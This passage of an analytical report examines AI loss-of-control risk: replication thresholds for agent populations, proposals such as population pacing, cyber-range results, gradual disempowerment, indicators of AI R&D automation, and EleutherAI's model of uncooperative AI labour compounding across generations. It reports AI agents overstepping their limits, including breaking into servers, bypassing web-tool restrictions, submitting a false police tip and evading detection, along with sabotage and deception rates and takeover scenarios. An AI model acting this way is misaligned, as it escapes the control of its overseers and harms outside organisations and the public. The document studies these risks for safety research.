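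*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compared RepliBench with a study with more positive results by Pan and colleagues, whose agents started with direct access to the target. It concluded that neither had shown sustained replication against realistic obstacles such as obtaining resources and avoiding detection. In November 2026, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) still estimated replication ability by combining success rates on separate steps, which can miss failures between steps. Qwen3.5-122B, for example, most often failed when the agent that had broken in was supposed to hand over to a helper.

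The collaboration gain remains the largest gap. Air and colleagues ran one agent at a time, sometimes with a helper, and that pair counts as a single unit under Crawley and Tanaka's definition. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about whether 100 agents would succeed more often than one.

The size of the starting population also matters, and people may supply the first agents. Experts who discussed the replication results in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using AI agents than about agents escaping on their own. A criminal with enough rented servers could start with a population above the threshold, while a population starting from one escaped copy would first have to grow through sizes at which it is expected to shrink.

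### Ecological red teaming and population pacing

Crawley and Tanaka propose ecological red teaming, which would test whether a population can grow, whereas Microsoft and Anthropic tested groups whose size people had fixed. Evaluators would measure how success at gaining computers or copying a model out changes with group size, how many units the captured computers could support, and how quickly defenders remove unauthorised agents. Crawley and Tanaka also propose population pacing, in which a developer would increase group size gradually, estimate the critical population size along the way, and stay below it.

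Each new model generation would need a new estimate. In the worked example, a developer might cap its groups at 400 agents, below the threshold of 463. If the next model raised the success rate of 16 agents from 10 to 15 percent, the threshold would drop to about 90, and the old cap would be far too high.

Good estimates would require many agent runs, as Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge. In their example, going from 16 to 128 agents raises the success rate from 10 to about 16 percent. A laboratory would need about 450 attempts at each group size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The 128-agent attempts alone would take nearly 58,000 agent runs. A sandbox also cannot provide a realistic loss rate, because that depends on defenders at many other organisations.

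Developers would also have to decide which agents to count toward the cap. OpenAI could already run the equivalent of millions of workers in 2025, so a cap of a few hundred on all instances would end most of its business. It makes more sense to cap each group of agents that can share discoveries. Separating groups could then reduce the risk without reducing the total number of agents, but only if the separation holds, which it did not at OpenAI in July 2026.

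Others have proposed cruder limits. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) wants to outlaw large swarms because people can keep track of perhaps fewer than ten agents. His limit needs no estimate of β, but it would have ruled out the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. Reid and colleagues list caps on population, resources and total spending among the few measures an organisation can take against rogue replication by its own agents. They consider this threat at the edge of what the organisation can control.

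Crawley and Tanaka offer population pacing as an addition to a better-known proposal about capability. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow how quickly they make models more capable, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly behaved group of agents might do with greater abilities. Under Amodei's three-step plan, outside evaluators would work inside AI companies with access like that of employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

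In the model's terms, slowing capability keeps the critical population size from falling too quickly, and population pacing keeps actual groups below it. An advantage of population pacing is that a company can apply it to models it already has. But developers can't cap how many copies other people run of a freely downloadable model, such as the Qwen models in the replication tests. Slowing capability would at least delay more capable downloadable models, if their developers slowed down too.

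Both proposals depend heavily on who enforces them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. His objection applies especially to population pacing, because a company that profits from running more agents would be estimating how many are safe. Crawley and Tanaka ask companies to make their results available for oversight, which would help only if outsiders could also check the tests.

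### Growth is not yet takeover

A population above its critical size has taken over only the computers it runs on. Criminals already hijack many computers to mine cryptocurrency, and people still control the world. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents could seize the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would not be a takeover if people could later regain control, however high the cost.

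The equation counts agents but leaves out what they control. Companies already authorize large numbers of agents to run and give them access to important systems. A takeover by those agents might not require their population to grow, and they would not need to steal computers.

Growth would still make a takeover harder to stop. As a rogue deployment spread to new machines, switching off known data centres would become less effective. Defenders would have to find and disable every copy, because any they missed could restart the growth if there were enough of them, or if they were capable enough to spread alone.

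## Access to infrastructure and control of the economy

How close an AI population is to takeover depends partly on what its agents can access. In 2026 tests, single agents carried out complete attacks on simulated company and industrial networks that had no defenders, and agents doing routine tasks took actions on real government websites that they should not have taken. AI also does a growing share of economic work, including much of the programming at AI companies. There is much less evidence about what agents would still control after people tried to shut them out.

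### Granted access, obtainable access and lasting control

Granted access is what people have given the agents, such as a company's email account or an advertising budget. Obtainable access is what the agents could gain by breaking in, or by paying or persuading someone. Lasting control is what they would still hold after people tried to take it away.

An agent that pays a firm's invoices might be allowed to spend up to $10,000 a day. That budget is its granted access. If the mailbox it reads contains a password that would let it raise the limit, the rest of the firm's money is obtainable. But if the bank can freeze the account within an hour, the agent has no lasting control over any of the money, though it could do a lot of damage in that hour.

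OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access at Hugging Face but had no lasting control, because Hugging Face locked them out. They came a little closer to lasting control on OpenAI's own server, where later agents got back in using what earlier ones had left behind.

Takeover requires lasting control, which agents can have because people are unable to remove them, or because removing them would cost too much. Suppose officials suspect that the agents running a port are about to seize it. If a shutdown costs C and would reliably prevent a seizure that costs L, it is worthwhile only if the officials put the chance of a seizure above

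C ÷ L.

If C is $1 billion and L is $50 billion, a suspicion of 2 percent is enough to justify stopping the agents. If the port then dismisses the staff who could run it by hand, C might rise to $20 billion, and officials would need to be 40 percent sure. The agents' abilities and permissions would not have changed, but people would be much less likely to stop them in time.

### Attacks on simulated networks

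AISI measures obtainable access with two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must complete a long chain of actions. The Last Ones imitates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. Cooling Tower imitates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery, in 7 steps. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network.

AISI's March 2026 paper on the ranges compared models released over 18 months. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate range rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best single run completed 22. On the industrial range, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps.

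Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower when AISI first tested it. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer parts of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, we cannot be sure that Mythos Preview is better than GPT-5.5, since its six successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent.

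Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. OpenAI's hardware could have supported roughly 190,000 such attempts a day in autumn 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the company's token output. A large AI population would probably run out of reachable networks long before it ran out of computing power.

AISI also tracks narrower hacking tasks. It estimates the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which raises the growth rate from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. Leaving out any one model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. Mythos Preview succeeded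 in every attempt at the six longest tasks, so these tasks can no longer measure how good the best models are.

The ranges are far easier than well-defended networks. They have no active defenders and no defensive software, as AISI notes, and an agent pays no penalty for setting off alerts. To see how much this could matter, suppose defenders had a 5 percent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps and throwing the agent out. It would get through unnoticed with probability

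0.95^32 ≈ 19%,

and a 60 percent success rate would drop to about 12 percent. A population attacking a hundred similar networks could still expect about 12 successes, though the first alarms would probably put other defenders on guard. Real detection would not be so even, and a cautious agent could learn to avoid the noisiest steps.

David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, is more critical in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. He thinks current tests cover only basic skills and are very far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. His company sells such testing, but AISI's list of missing defences supports his view. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) finds that the public evidence shows a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but leaves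 the practical gain in finding them unclear.

The ranges also measure only whether an agent can get in and reach its target, not whether it can keep control, because nobody tries to evict it. Freely downloadable models, which no developer can switch off, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months on AISI's cyber tests in 2025, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. With a lag of 6 to 10 months, downloadable models would be able to match Mythos Preview's results between late 2026 and early 2027. AISI cautions that the past gap does not predict whether they will repeat this particular jump.

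### The reach of ordinary agents

Agents often don't need to break into a system to affect the outside world. On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it had been assigned to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The tip ended up as spam, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. One false tip does little harm, but a large population of agents could send enough of them through a public form to bury the genuine ones.

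Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts unintended actions by Claude into four groups. In one, Claude misused access it had been given by submitting sensitive forms on real websites. In the other three, it went beyond the access it had been given: it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

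None of this was lasting control. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. This cost little because no customer depended on those evaluations. Cutting access for agents that customers rely on would be far more expensive, so Anthropic's quick response is weak evidence that companies would act as fast when their revenue was at stake.

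The measured rate at which agents overstep depends heavily on what counts as overstepping. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs (21 percent), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

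Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, of about 481 million transcripts. It found only four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems that were at least as serious as those the company already knew about, or about one in 120 million. But most of the agents in these transcripts probably had no internet access, and many were not doing security work, so they had little opportunity to break in. The two counts also use different standards, because an action can affect someone without being a break-in. For takeover capability, the 21 percent is better evidence of what happens when a capable agent has a hard hacking task and an open internet connection, while the larger search is better evidence of how rarely agents in general are in that position.

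All four intrusions happened because a test that was supposed to be offline was connected to the real internet. The search also shows that an intrusion can go unnoticed for months, and people cannot withdraw access that they don't know an agent has. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, found three of the intrusions. Anthropic found the fourth only in August, although an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January.

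### Losing influence without a plot

Dependence on AI could give it lasting control without any attack. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments currently serve people fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they will.
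2. They do so partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both forms of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Influence lost in one system leads to losses in the others. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for more of it.
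6. With enough such losses, people can no longer command resources or shape outcomes, and may even struggle to meet their basic needs.

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70 percent. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them, and most buyers can pay because they work. If AI does the work, most income no longer goes to workers, and they lose their influence over what the economy produces. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to competitors that don't.

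Governments depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. The comparison shows that a state's source of money affects how it treats people, but not that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived.

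Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure necessities such as land and energy. Relative disempowerment would be hard to notice because GDP and living standards could keep rising. In their simple model, wages rise as AI automates the first tasks, then collapse before automation is complete, so high wages would also be weak evidence that people were keeping their influence.

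This can happen without anyone attempting a takeover, but it gives AI systems more access and weakens human defences, and either change would make a later attempt easier. An AI population might defeat a society that has forgotten how to run its administration without AI, even if it could not defeat one that still knew how.

### Would people let it happen?

The most natural reply is that people would still own the AI. If labour's share of income fell to zero, the income would go to human shareholders, and governments could tax and redistribute it. A falling labour share would then be a sign that power was moving from workers to owners, which is a serious problem but different from AI takeover.

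Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough. They expect AI labour to be too fast and complex for people to oversee, so owners might keep the legal right to give orders without understanding what they were approving. Redistribution would also make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. Much depends on whether owners can use trustworthy AI systems to check other AI systems. Shareholders today do not understand most of what their companies do either, but they rely on human managers and auditors who can refuse to cooperate.

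People might also notice the problem and use one system to correct another, such as by regulating companies. Kulveit and colleagues answer that systems influence each other in both directions. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its wealth to influence governments and public attitudes. This is a good reason not to rely on checks and balances, though governments did eventually regulate tobacco. But the tobacco companies' opponents were voters and officials whose cooperation governments still needed, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken that need.

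*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI would differ from earlier machines, which destroyed some jobs and created others. A calculator automated arithmetic but left people to decide when to use it, while AI may take over such decisions too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technical progress. If AI stalled while some essential tasks still needed people, those people would keep their bargaining power, and under the simple wage model they might be very well paid. Rapid progress in 2026 makes an early stall less likely, but it does not show that every essential task will be automated.

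Another weakness is that the argument has no threshold for how far the labour share would have to fall, or how many decisions AI would have to make, before people could no longer recover. Kulveit and colleagues do suggest tracking AI's share of GDP (separately from labour and capital), the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the amount of money it spends unsupervised.

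### Indicators from inside AI companies

More detailed proposals exist for AI research, where dependence could matter especially because the industry's products include the next generation of AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators of how far such automation has gone and whether people can keep up with it. They define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a company needs and the oversight it achieves.

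The best-known figures are for programming. AI was generating half of Google's new code by early 2026, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI tools every day. Both figures are old, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. The survey also covers software developers in general, who may use AI differently from AI researchers.

One of the 14 indicators, the capital share of research spending, is

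computing costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

The capital share, the fraction of a laboratory's spending that goes to computing, should rise as AI takes over work that companies used to pay people to do. But it can also rise for other reasons. A laboratory that spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75 percent. If it spends another $4 billion on a bigger training run, the share rises to 83 percent, even though AI has taken over no more of the researchers' work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity and suggest checking how the company divides its computing between training AI models and running them internally.

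Phil Trammell's broader version measures how far an activity could sustain itself without human labour anywhere in its supply chain. A laboratory might automate all its research and still score low, because people build its chips and maintain its power supply. Trammell's version is therefore more relevant to whether an AI population could become self-sufficient.

Permission lists measure granted access most directly. A company would record which actions its AI systems may take, such as changing live code or starting a training run, and how much human approval each requires. Companies that use agents already make these decisions, so most of the remaining work is collecting them across teams and keeping the list up to date. Even complete lists from the AI companies would leave out the permissions that agents hold at electricity companies, banks and armed forces, which each operator would have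 to provide.

Most of the indicators show automation only after it has happened. Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and might understate automation to avoid government intervention. Progress may also depend on one remaining human task, such as choosing research directions, in which case AI could do nearly all the work without speeding research up much. Automating that last task might then greatly accelerate research but barely change the indicators.

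### Why doing the work is not the same as controlling it

The share of work that AI does can be a poor measure of how much it controls. If AI writes 99 percent of a company's code, but engineers read every change and only they can deploy it, the AI controls little. Another company, where AI writes only 1 percent of the code, has given AI far more control if nobody reviews that code and it determines who can log in to all the other systems.

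Human approval can also stop being a real check even if the rules stay the same. Reviewers who can properly check 1,000 changes a day can check everything if AI produces 500. If it produces 5,000, they can check only a fifth and must either approve the rest at a glance or delay the work. The permission list would read "human approval required" in both cases. Chan and colleagues warn that documented permissions may differ from practice, and propose tracking how many AI-made changes have defects at each level of review.

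Counting decisions can also overstate an AI system's power. A system may make thousands of decisions a day that people can easily reverse, such as which advertisement to show, but people could turn it off tomorrow and carry on. Takeover capability depends on whether AI systems can take an important action without real human consent, and whether people could stop them and manage without them afterwards.

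A withdrawal drill, in which a bank or laboratory switches off its agents for a day, would test the second condition more directly than any of the 14 indicators. The organization would record which services failed, how long staff took to restore them, and whether any agent still had access. The results would give an estimate of C, the cost of shutting down, before an emergency. The drill would be limited because cooperative agents would not resist it and a day without AI is much easier to survive than a year.

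The table lists the 14 indicators, the published share of AI-written code, and the main economic measures from *Gradual Disempowerment*. Where an indicator has no value, the table gives the nearest available figure, if any.

| Indicator | Latest value or nearest figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | 80% success on software tasks that take experts 1 hour 10 minutes (early 2026) | Vague goals and long projects |
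| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | No comparable figure | Depends on the tasks and the people chosen |
| Sabotage caught in oversight tests | No comparable figure | Whether AI would attempt sabotage unprompted |
| Misalignment tests | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (Mythos 5, one cyber test) | Behaviour in ordinary research work |
| Computing needed for a fixed level of performance | Cost falling about 13-fold a year | Price is not computing, and AI may not be the cause |
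| Staff views on AI use | 47% of developers use AI tools daily (2025) | Actual productivity, and AI researchers in particular |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | No comparable figure | Whether the decisions were good |
| How researchers spend their time | No comparable figure | How carefully they review AI's work |
| Defects in AI-made work | No comparable figure | Defects that nobody finds |
| Attempts to subvert research | About 1,200 OpenAI agents on an unauthorised message board (July 2026) | Attempts that nobody detects |
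| Number and performance of researchers | No comparable figure | Staff changes that have other causes |
| How companies divide their computing | No comparable figure | Changes in efficiency or customer demand |
| Capital share of research spending | No comparable figure | Whether money went to automation or bigger training runs |
| AI permission lists | No comparable figure | Access that agents could gain for themselves |
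| Share of new code written by AI | 50% at Google (early 2026), since overtaken | Who reviews the code and what it controls |
| Labour's share of US GDP | About 60% | Who makes economic decisions |
| Consumer spending as a share of US GDP | About 70% | How far AI guides what people buy |
| AI's share of GDP | No comparable figure | Whether people could withdraw the AI |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | No comparable figure | Whether people could reverse the decisions |

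## EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

AI systems that help build their successors could pass on a tendency to resist human direction, and that tendency could become more common with each generation. In August 2026 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a mathematical model of this process. Under its central assumptions, the uncooperative share of the AI labour that goes into building new AI grows from 5 percent to about 25 percent. Fairly small changes to the assumptions keep the share below 10 percent or let it reach 100 percent.

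EleutherAI's model concerns whether people can rely on the work AI does, while most of the indicators in the previous section measure how much work it does. The model is therefore mainly about propensity, not takeover capability.

### Two pools and a leak

AI work is cooperative if the AIs doing it accept human oversight and the work tends to produce successors that accept it too. Developers would object to uncooperative work if they could audit it much better, and it tends to produce successors whose work they would also object to. For example, an agent that weakens the next model's safety training is doing uncooperative work.

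EleutherAI's model measures uncooperative labour as the share of tasks on which AI agents work against their developers. A share of 5 percent could mean that one agent in twenty is always uncooperative, or that every agent is uncooperative on one task in twenty. The model treats these cases alike, although a few permanently uncooperative agents would probably be more dangerous because they could pursue a plan across tasks. It also doesn't assume that uncooperative agents work together.

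People and cooperative AI also produce some uncooperative work by accident, for instance by rewarding the wrong behaviour in training. This is called leakage. It goes in only one direction, because carelessness is unlikely to make AI more cooperative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| q_u | Uncooperative share of AI labour | 5% today |
| q_c | Cooperative share of AI labour | 95% today |
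| q_h | Human labour divided by AI labour | 5 today |
| k_cu, k_hu | Leakage from cooperative AI and from people | 6.2% each |
| k_uu | How well uncooperative work reproduces itself, compared with cooperative work | 1 (equally well) |
| O | Share of uncooperative work that people and cooperative AI have found and corrected | 28% today |
| δ | Part of the corrected work that is lost instead of redirected to good use | 0.7 |
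| γ | How quickly new systems replace old ones | 1.75 |

New uncooperative work comes from both kinds of leakage and from the uncooperative pool itself:

G = k_cu × q_c + k_hu × q_h + k_uu × q_u.

Correction removes a fraction O of it, which leaves

F_u = (1 − O) × G.

The total amount of new labour is everything that people and both pools produce, minus the corrected work that is lost:

F = q_c + q_h + k_uu × q_u − δ × O × G.

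The uncooperative share then moves towards its share of new labour:

change in q_u = γ × (F_u ÷ F − q_u).

The model measures this change per unit of growth in AI labour, not per month. One unit is growth by a factor of about 2.7. Human labour stays constant, so q_h shrinks as AI labour grows.

### From 5 to 25 percent

The starting values come from a few public measurements. OpenAI's monitors found deception rates of about 4.8 percent for o3 and 1.6 percent for the later GPT-5.2 Thinking. In Google DeepMind's audits, Gemini models sabotaged 2 to 3 percent of simulated coding and research tasks. EleutherAI uses an observed rate of 2.5 percent and assumes that people notice half of all misbehaviour, which makes the true rate 5 percent. In Anthropic's audits, scores for known kinds of misbehaviour halve about every four months. From this, EleutherAI infers that developers have fixed about 56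 percent of the misbehaviour they have found, or 28 percent of the total.

Nobody has measured leakage. EleutherAI works backwards, choosing the value that would keep today's uncooperative share roughly stable. Putting the central values into the equations confirms that it does:

G = 0.062 × 0.95 + 0.062 × 5 + 1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.419,

F_u = 0.72 × 0.419 ≈ 0.302,

F = 0.95 + 5 + 0.05 − 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.419 ≈ 5.92.

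Uncooperative work makes up 0.302 ÷ 5.92, or 5.1 percent, of new labour, so the share barely moves. Solving the full model forward from there gives approximately this path:

| AI labour compared with human labour | Uncooperative share of AI labour | Share corrected (O) | Uncooperative share of new labour | Part of new uncooperative work due to leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth (today) | 5% | 28% | 5% | 88% |
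| Equal | 6% | 27% | 7% | 67% |
| 10 times | 10% | 26% | 11% | 38% |
| Long run | 25% | 19% | 25% | 16% |

The last column shows why the share grows. While people do most of the work, uncooperative AI has little influence on the next generation, and nearly all uncooperative work starts as someone's mistake. As AI takes over the work, each generation of AI increasingly shapes the next, so uncooperative work can build on itself. Without this self-reproduction, leakage would keep the share near 5 percent. The share also grows because O falls. If people kept correcting 28 percent, the share would settle at about 16 percent.

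### How fast the share grows

EleutherAI assumes that AI labour doubles every five months and equals human labour after about a year, a point it calls parity. On the central path, the uncooperative share passes 10 percent about 1.4 years after parity and takes more than five years to pass 20 percent.

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with seven uncertain quantities drawn at random from ranges. Most of these paths moved faster than the central one. Of those that ended above 20 percent, the median passed that level about 1.4 years after parity. The fastest quarter passed it within about five months, and the slowest quarter took more than three years.

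In 35 percent of the sampled worlds, the share stayed below 10 percent, a threshold that EleutherAI calls somewhat arbitrary. The 35 percent figure depends on the ranges sampled, so it is not an estimate of the chance that things go well. For example, EleutherAI drew k_uu from 0.85 to 1.35, which lets uncooperative work reproduce up to 35 percent better than cooperative work but at most 15 percent worse.

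AI labour may already be closer to parity than the model assumes. EleutherAI put the speed-up from AI at about 20 percent, where 100 percent is parity. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of AI. If AI accounted for the whole increase, Anthropic would be roughly at parity nearly a year ahead of the central path. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most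 informative.

EleutherAI argues that faster progress would change only the dates, because its model sets every rate per doubling of AI labour, but this holds only if safety work speeds up as well. If AI labour began to double every two and a half months while known misbehaviour still took four months to halve, developers would fix problems half as fast relative to AI's growth. In the model, a fix rate below the central value leads to full takeover by the uncooperative pool.

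### How fragile the 25 percent is

Changing one assumption at a time moves the long-run result a great deal:

| Change | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Leakage from AI is half as high | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces about 30% less well | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much effort goes into finding misbehaviour | Just under 10% |
| Developers fix known misbehaviour six times as fast | Just under 10% |
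| Only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads itself | About 1.5% |

Extremely fast fixes alone would still leave the share at about 8 percent, because developers can fix only what they have found. Today's uncooperative share affects the long-run result only because EleutherAI uses it to estimate leakage. The evidence is consistent with an observed rate of misbehaviour from 1 to 5 percent. A rate of 1.25 percent would roughly halve the leakage estimate and bring the forecast close to the 10 percent line. A rate of 5 percent would nearly double the estimate, and the equations would then predict full takeover. We therefore can't determine from the available data which outcome to expect, even if every equation is right.

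The last row of the table concerns the model's most questionable assumption, that all misbehaviour is self-spreading. EleutherAI accepts that this is not true today. Its *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a shorter explanation of the model, says that uncooperative models and traits cannot yet survive without human help, and predicts that this will change. The prediction is plausible, since AI is taking over more of the work through which traits could spread. But an agent that cheats on a test doesn't necessarily make its successor cheat. The 25 percent is best read as a forecast for a world in which misbehaviour has become self-spreading.

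*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that a misaligned teacher model passed its misalignment to a student model even when the teacher only scored text the student had written. The student's misalignment appeared mostly on the kind of task where the teacher was misaligned. This experimental result shows one way misalignment can spread between models, but not how often this happens when a company trains a real model, or whether the student would pass the misalignment on to another model.

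Grouping all uncooperative work into one pool may hide faster growth in part of it. Suppose half the pool reproduces at 1.3 times the cooperative rate and half at 0.7 times, so that the average is 1, as in the central case. After five rounds of reproduction, the faster half would make up about 96 percent of the pool and the average would be nearly 1.3. With k_uu at 1.3, the equations lead to full takeover. Variation could also reduce the problem, because some misbehaviour may pass from one system to another and then stop spreading.

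EleutherAI also keeps leakage constant. It acknowledges a good objection, that more capable AI will pursue broader goals, which conflict with safety rules more often. It replies that the tests behind its estimate already put models in such conflicts. That is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show how models with much greater capabilities would resolve them. Fluctuations in leakage and self-reproduction also add risk, because a bad period can cause a permanent loss of control while a good period brings no permanent safety. When EleutherAI let both vary moderately over time, the share of worlds that stayed below 10 percent fell from 35 percent to between 25 and 29 percent.

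An economic model gives a more reassuring result. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, companies give computing power to AI agents that may divert some of it to unauthorised tasks. Diversion makes the remaining useful computing more valuable, which discourages further diversion. Pinter finds that agents would divert relatively little for now. Both results could be correct, since Pinter studies the use of computing power and EleutherAI follows a trait through generations of AI. Neither result rests on firm numbers, and the main numbers in Pinter's model came from asking AI models for plausible values.

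### No single handover

On EleutherAI's central path, the uncooperative share grows smoothly through parity, and the same forces operate before and after it. The path has no equivalent of the critical size in the Harvard–NTT model, past which a population's prospects change. The outcome depends on whether leakage, self-reproduction and correction stay within safe limits over many generations.

This affects how we should think about the moment when companies let AI run AI development. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) also describe a gradual process. They report that AI led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. They warn of a "misalignment cycle", in which misaligned agents build more capable successors that are also misaligned, much like self-reproduction in EleutherAI's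 model. But they define an end point for the process, when AI agents build their successors with no human directing, doing, reviewing or authorising the work. Companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028.

In EleutherAI's model, removing human labour changes little once AI labour is ten times as large, because people then contribute only about 9 percent of the total. The model probably understates people's importance, because their share of the work is a poor measure of their control. For example, taking away a manager's power to cancel a training run could be a turning point.

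EleutherAI acknowledges that the smoothness also comes partly from the model's assumptions. If leakage stays constant, nothing in the model makes the uncooperative share jump, but if leakage rises suddenly, so does the share. The model is therefore only weak evidence that loss of control would be gradual. It better supports the claims that a gradual loss is possible and that a company could reach parity in a good position and still lose control later.

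### Comparison with AI 2027

In the AI 2027 scenario, which the next section covers, Agent-3 cooperates some of the time, but its successor Agent-4 is almost wholly uncooperative. EleutherAI's model leaves out jumps of this kind, so EleutherAI represents this one by raising leakage to 90 percent when Agent-4 arrives. The uncooperative share is then about 25 percent when AI labour is ten times human labour, and close to 100 percent when it is a hundred times.

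Both accounts predict that AI will become harder to oversee as it does more of the work and that some warning signs will remain visible. They also imply that recovering from high leakage would require a drastic slowdown. EleutherAI calculates that with leakage at 90 percent, developers would have to become about 30 times better at both finding and fixing misbehaviour to hold the uncooperative share just above 10 percent.

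That figure roughly matches the scenario's more hopeful ending. By EleutherAI's reading, AI progress there slows about tenfold, which gives safety work ten times as long to keep up, and investment in safety also rises about tenfold. If progress grows with the square root of investment, the combined improvement is

10 × √10 ≈ 32.

The match is weak support for either account, because EleutherAI had to infer most of these numbers from a story.

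AI 2027 and EleutherAI's model differ mainly on leakage. In AI 2027 it rises sharply, then falls sharply after a breakthrough in alignment, while EleutherAI's model holds it constant. EleutherAI thinks that leakage changes too much in the scenario and too little in its own model. A sudden jump in leakage gives people a warning, because observed misbehaviour rises before the share they detect has time to fall. In a comparison run with constant high leakage and very low detection, the uncooperative pool took over without this warning.

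### An early warning from observed misbehaviour

EleutherAI hopes that a better version of the model could become an early-warning system. It would combine measurements of current AI with a forecast, so that companies and governments could see when they are on a dangerous path. This information can spread freely, and acting on it doesn't require a single regulator with the power to halt all AI development. EleutherAI does not claim to have built such a system.

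It did test a simple rule on its sampled worlds. At parity, the rule compares observed misbehaviour with today's level of about 2.5 percent:

| When the reading is taken | Good outcomes if misbehaviour is at or below today's level | Good outcomes if it is above today's level |
|---|---|---|
| No reading | 35% overall | 35% overall |
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is 5 times human labour | 79% | 22% |

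These percentages imply that the reading at parity would trigger an alarm in about 88 percent of the bad worlds, but also in about two thirds of the good ones. Companies would be reluctant to stop profitable work because of a signal with so many false alarms. The later reading is more accurate, with false alarms in about half of the good worlds, but it comes about a year after parity. By then, a quarter of the paths that end above 20 percent have already passed 20 percent.

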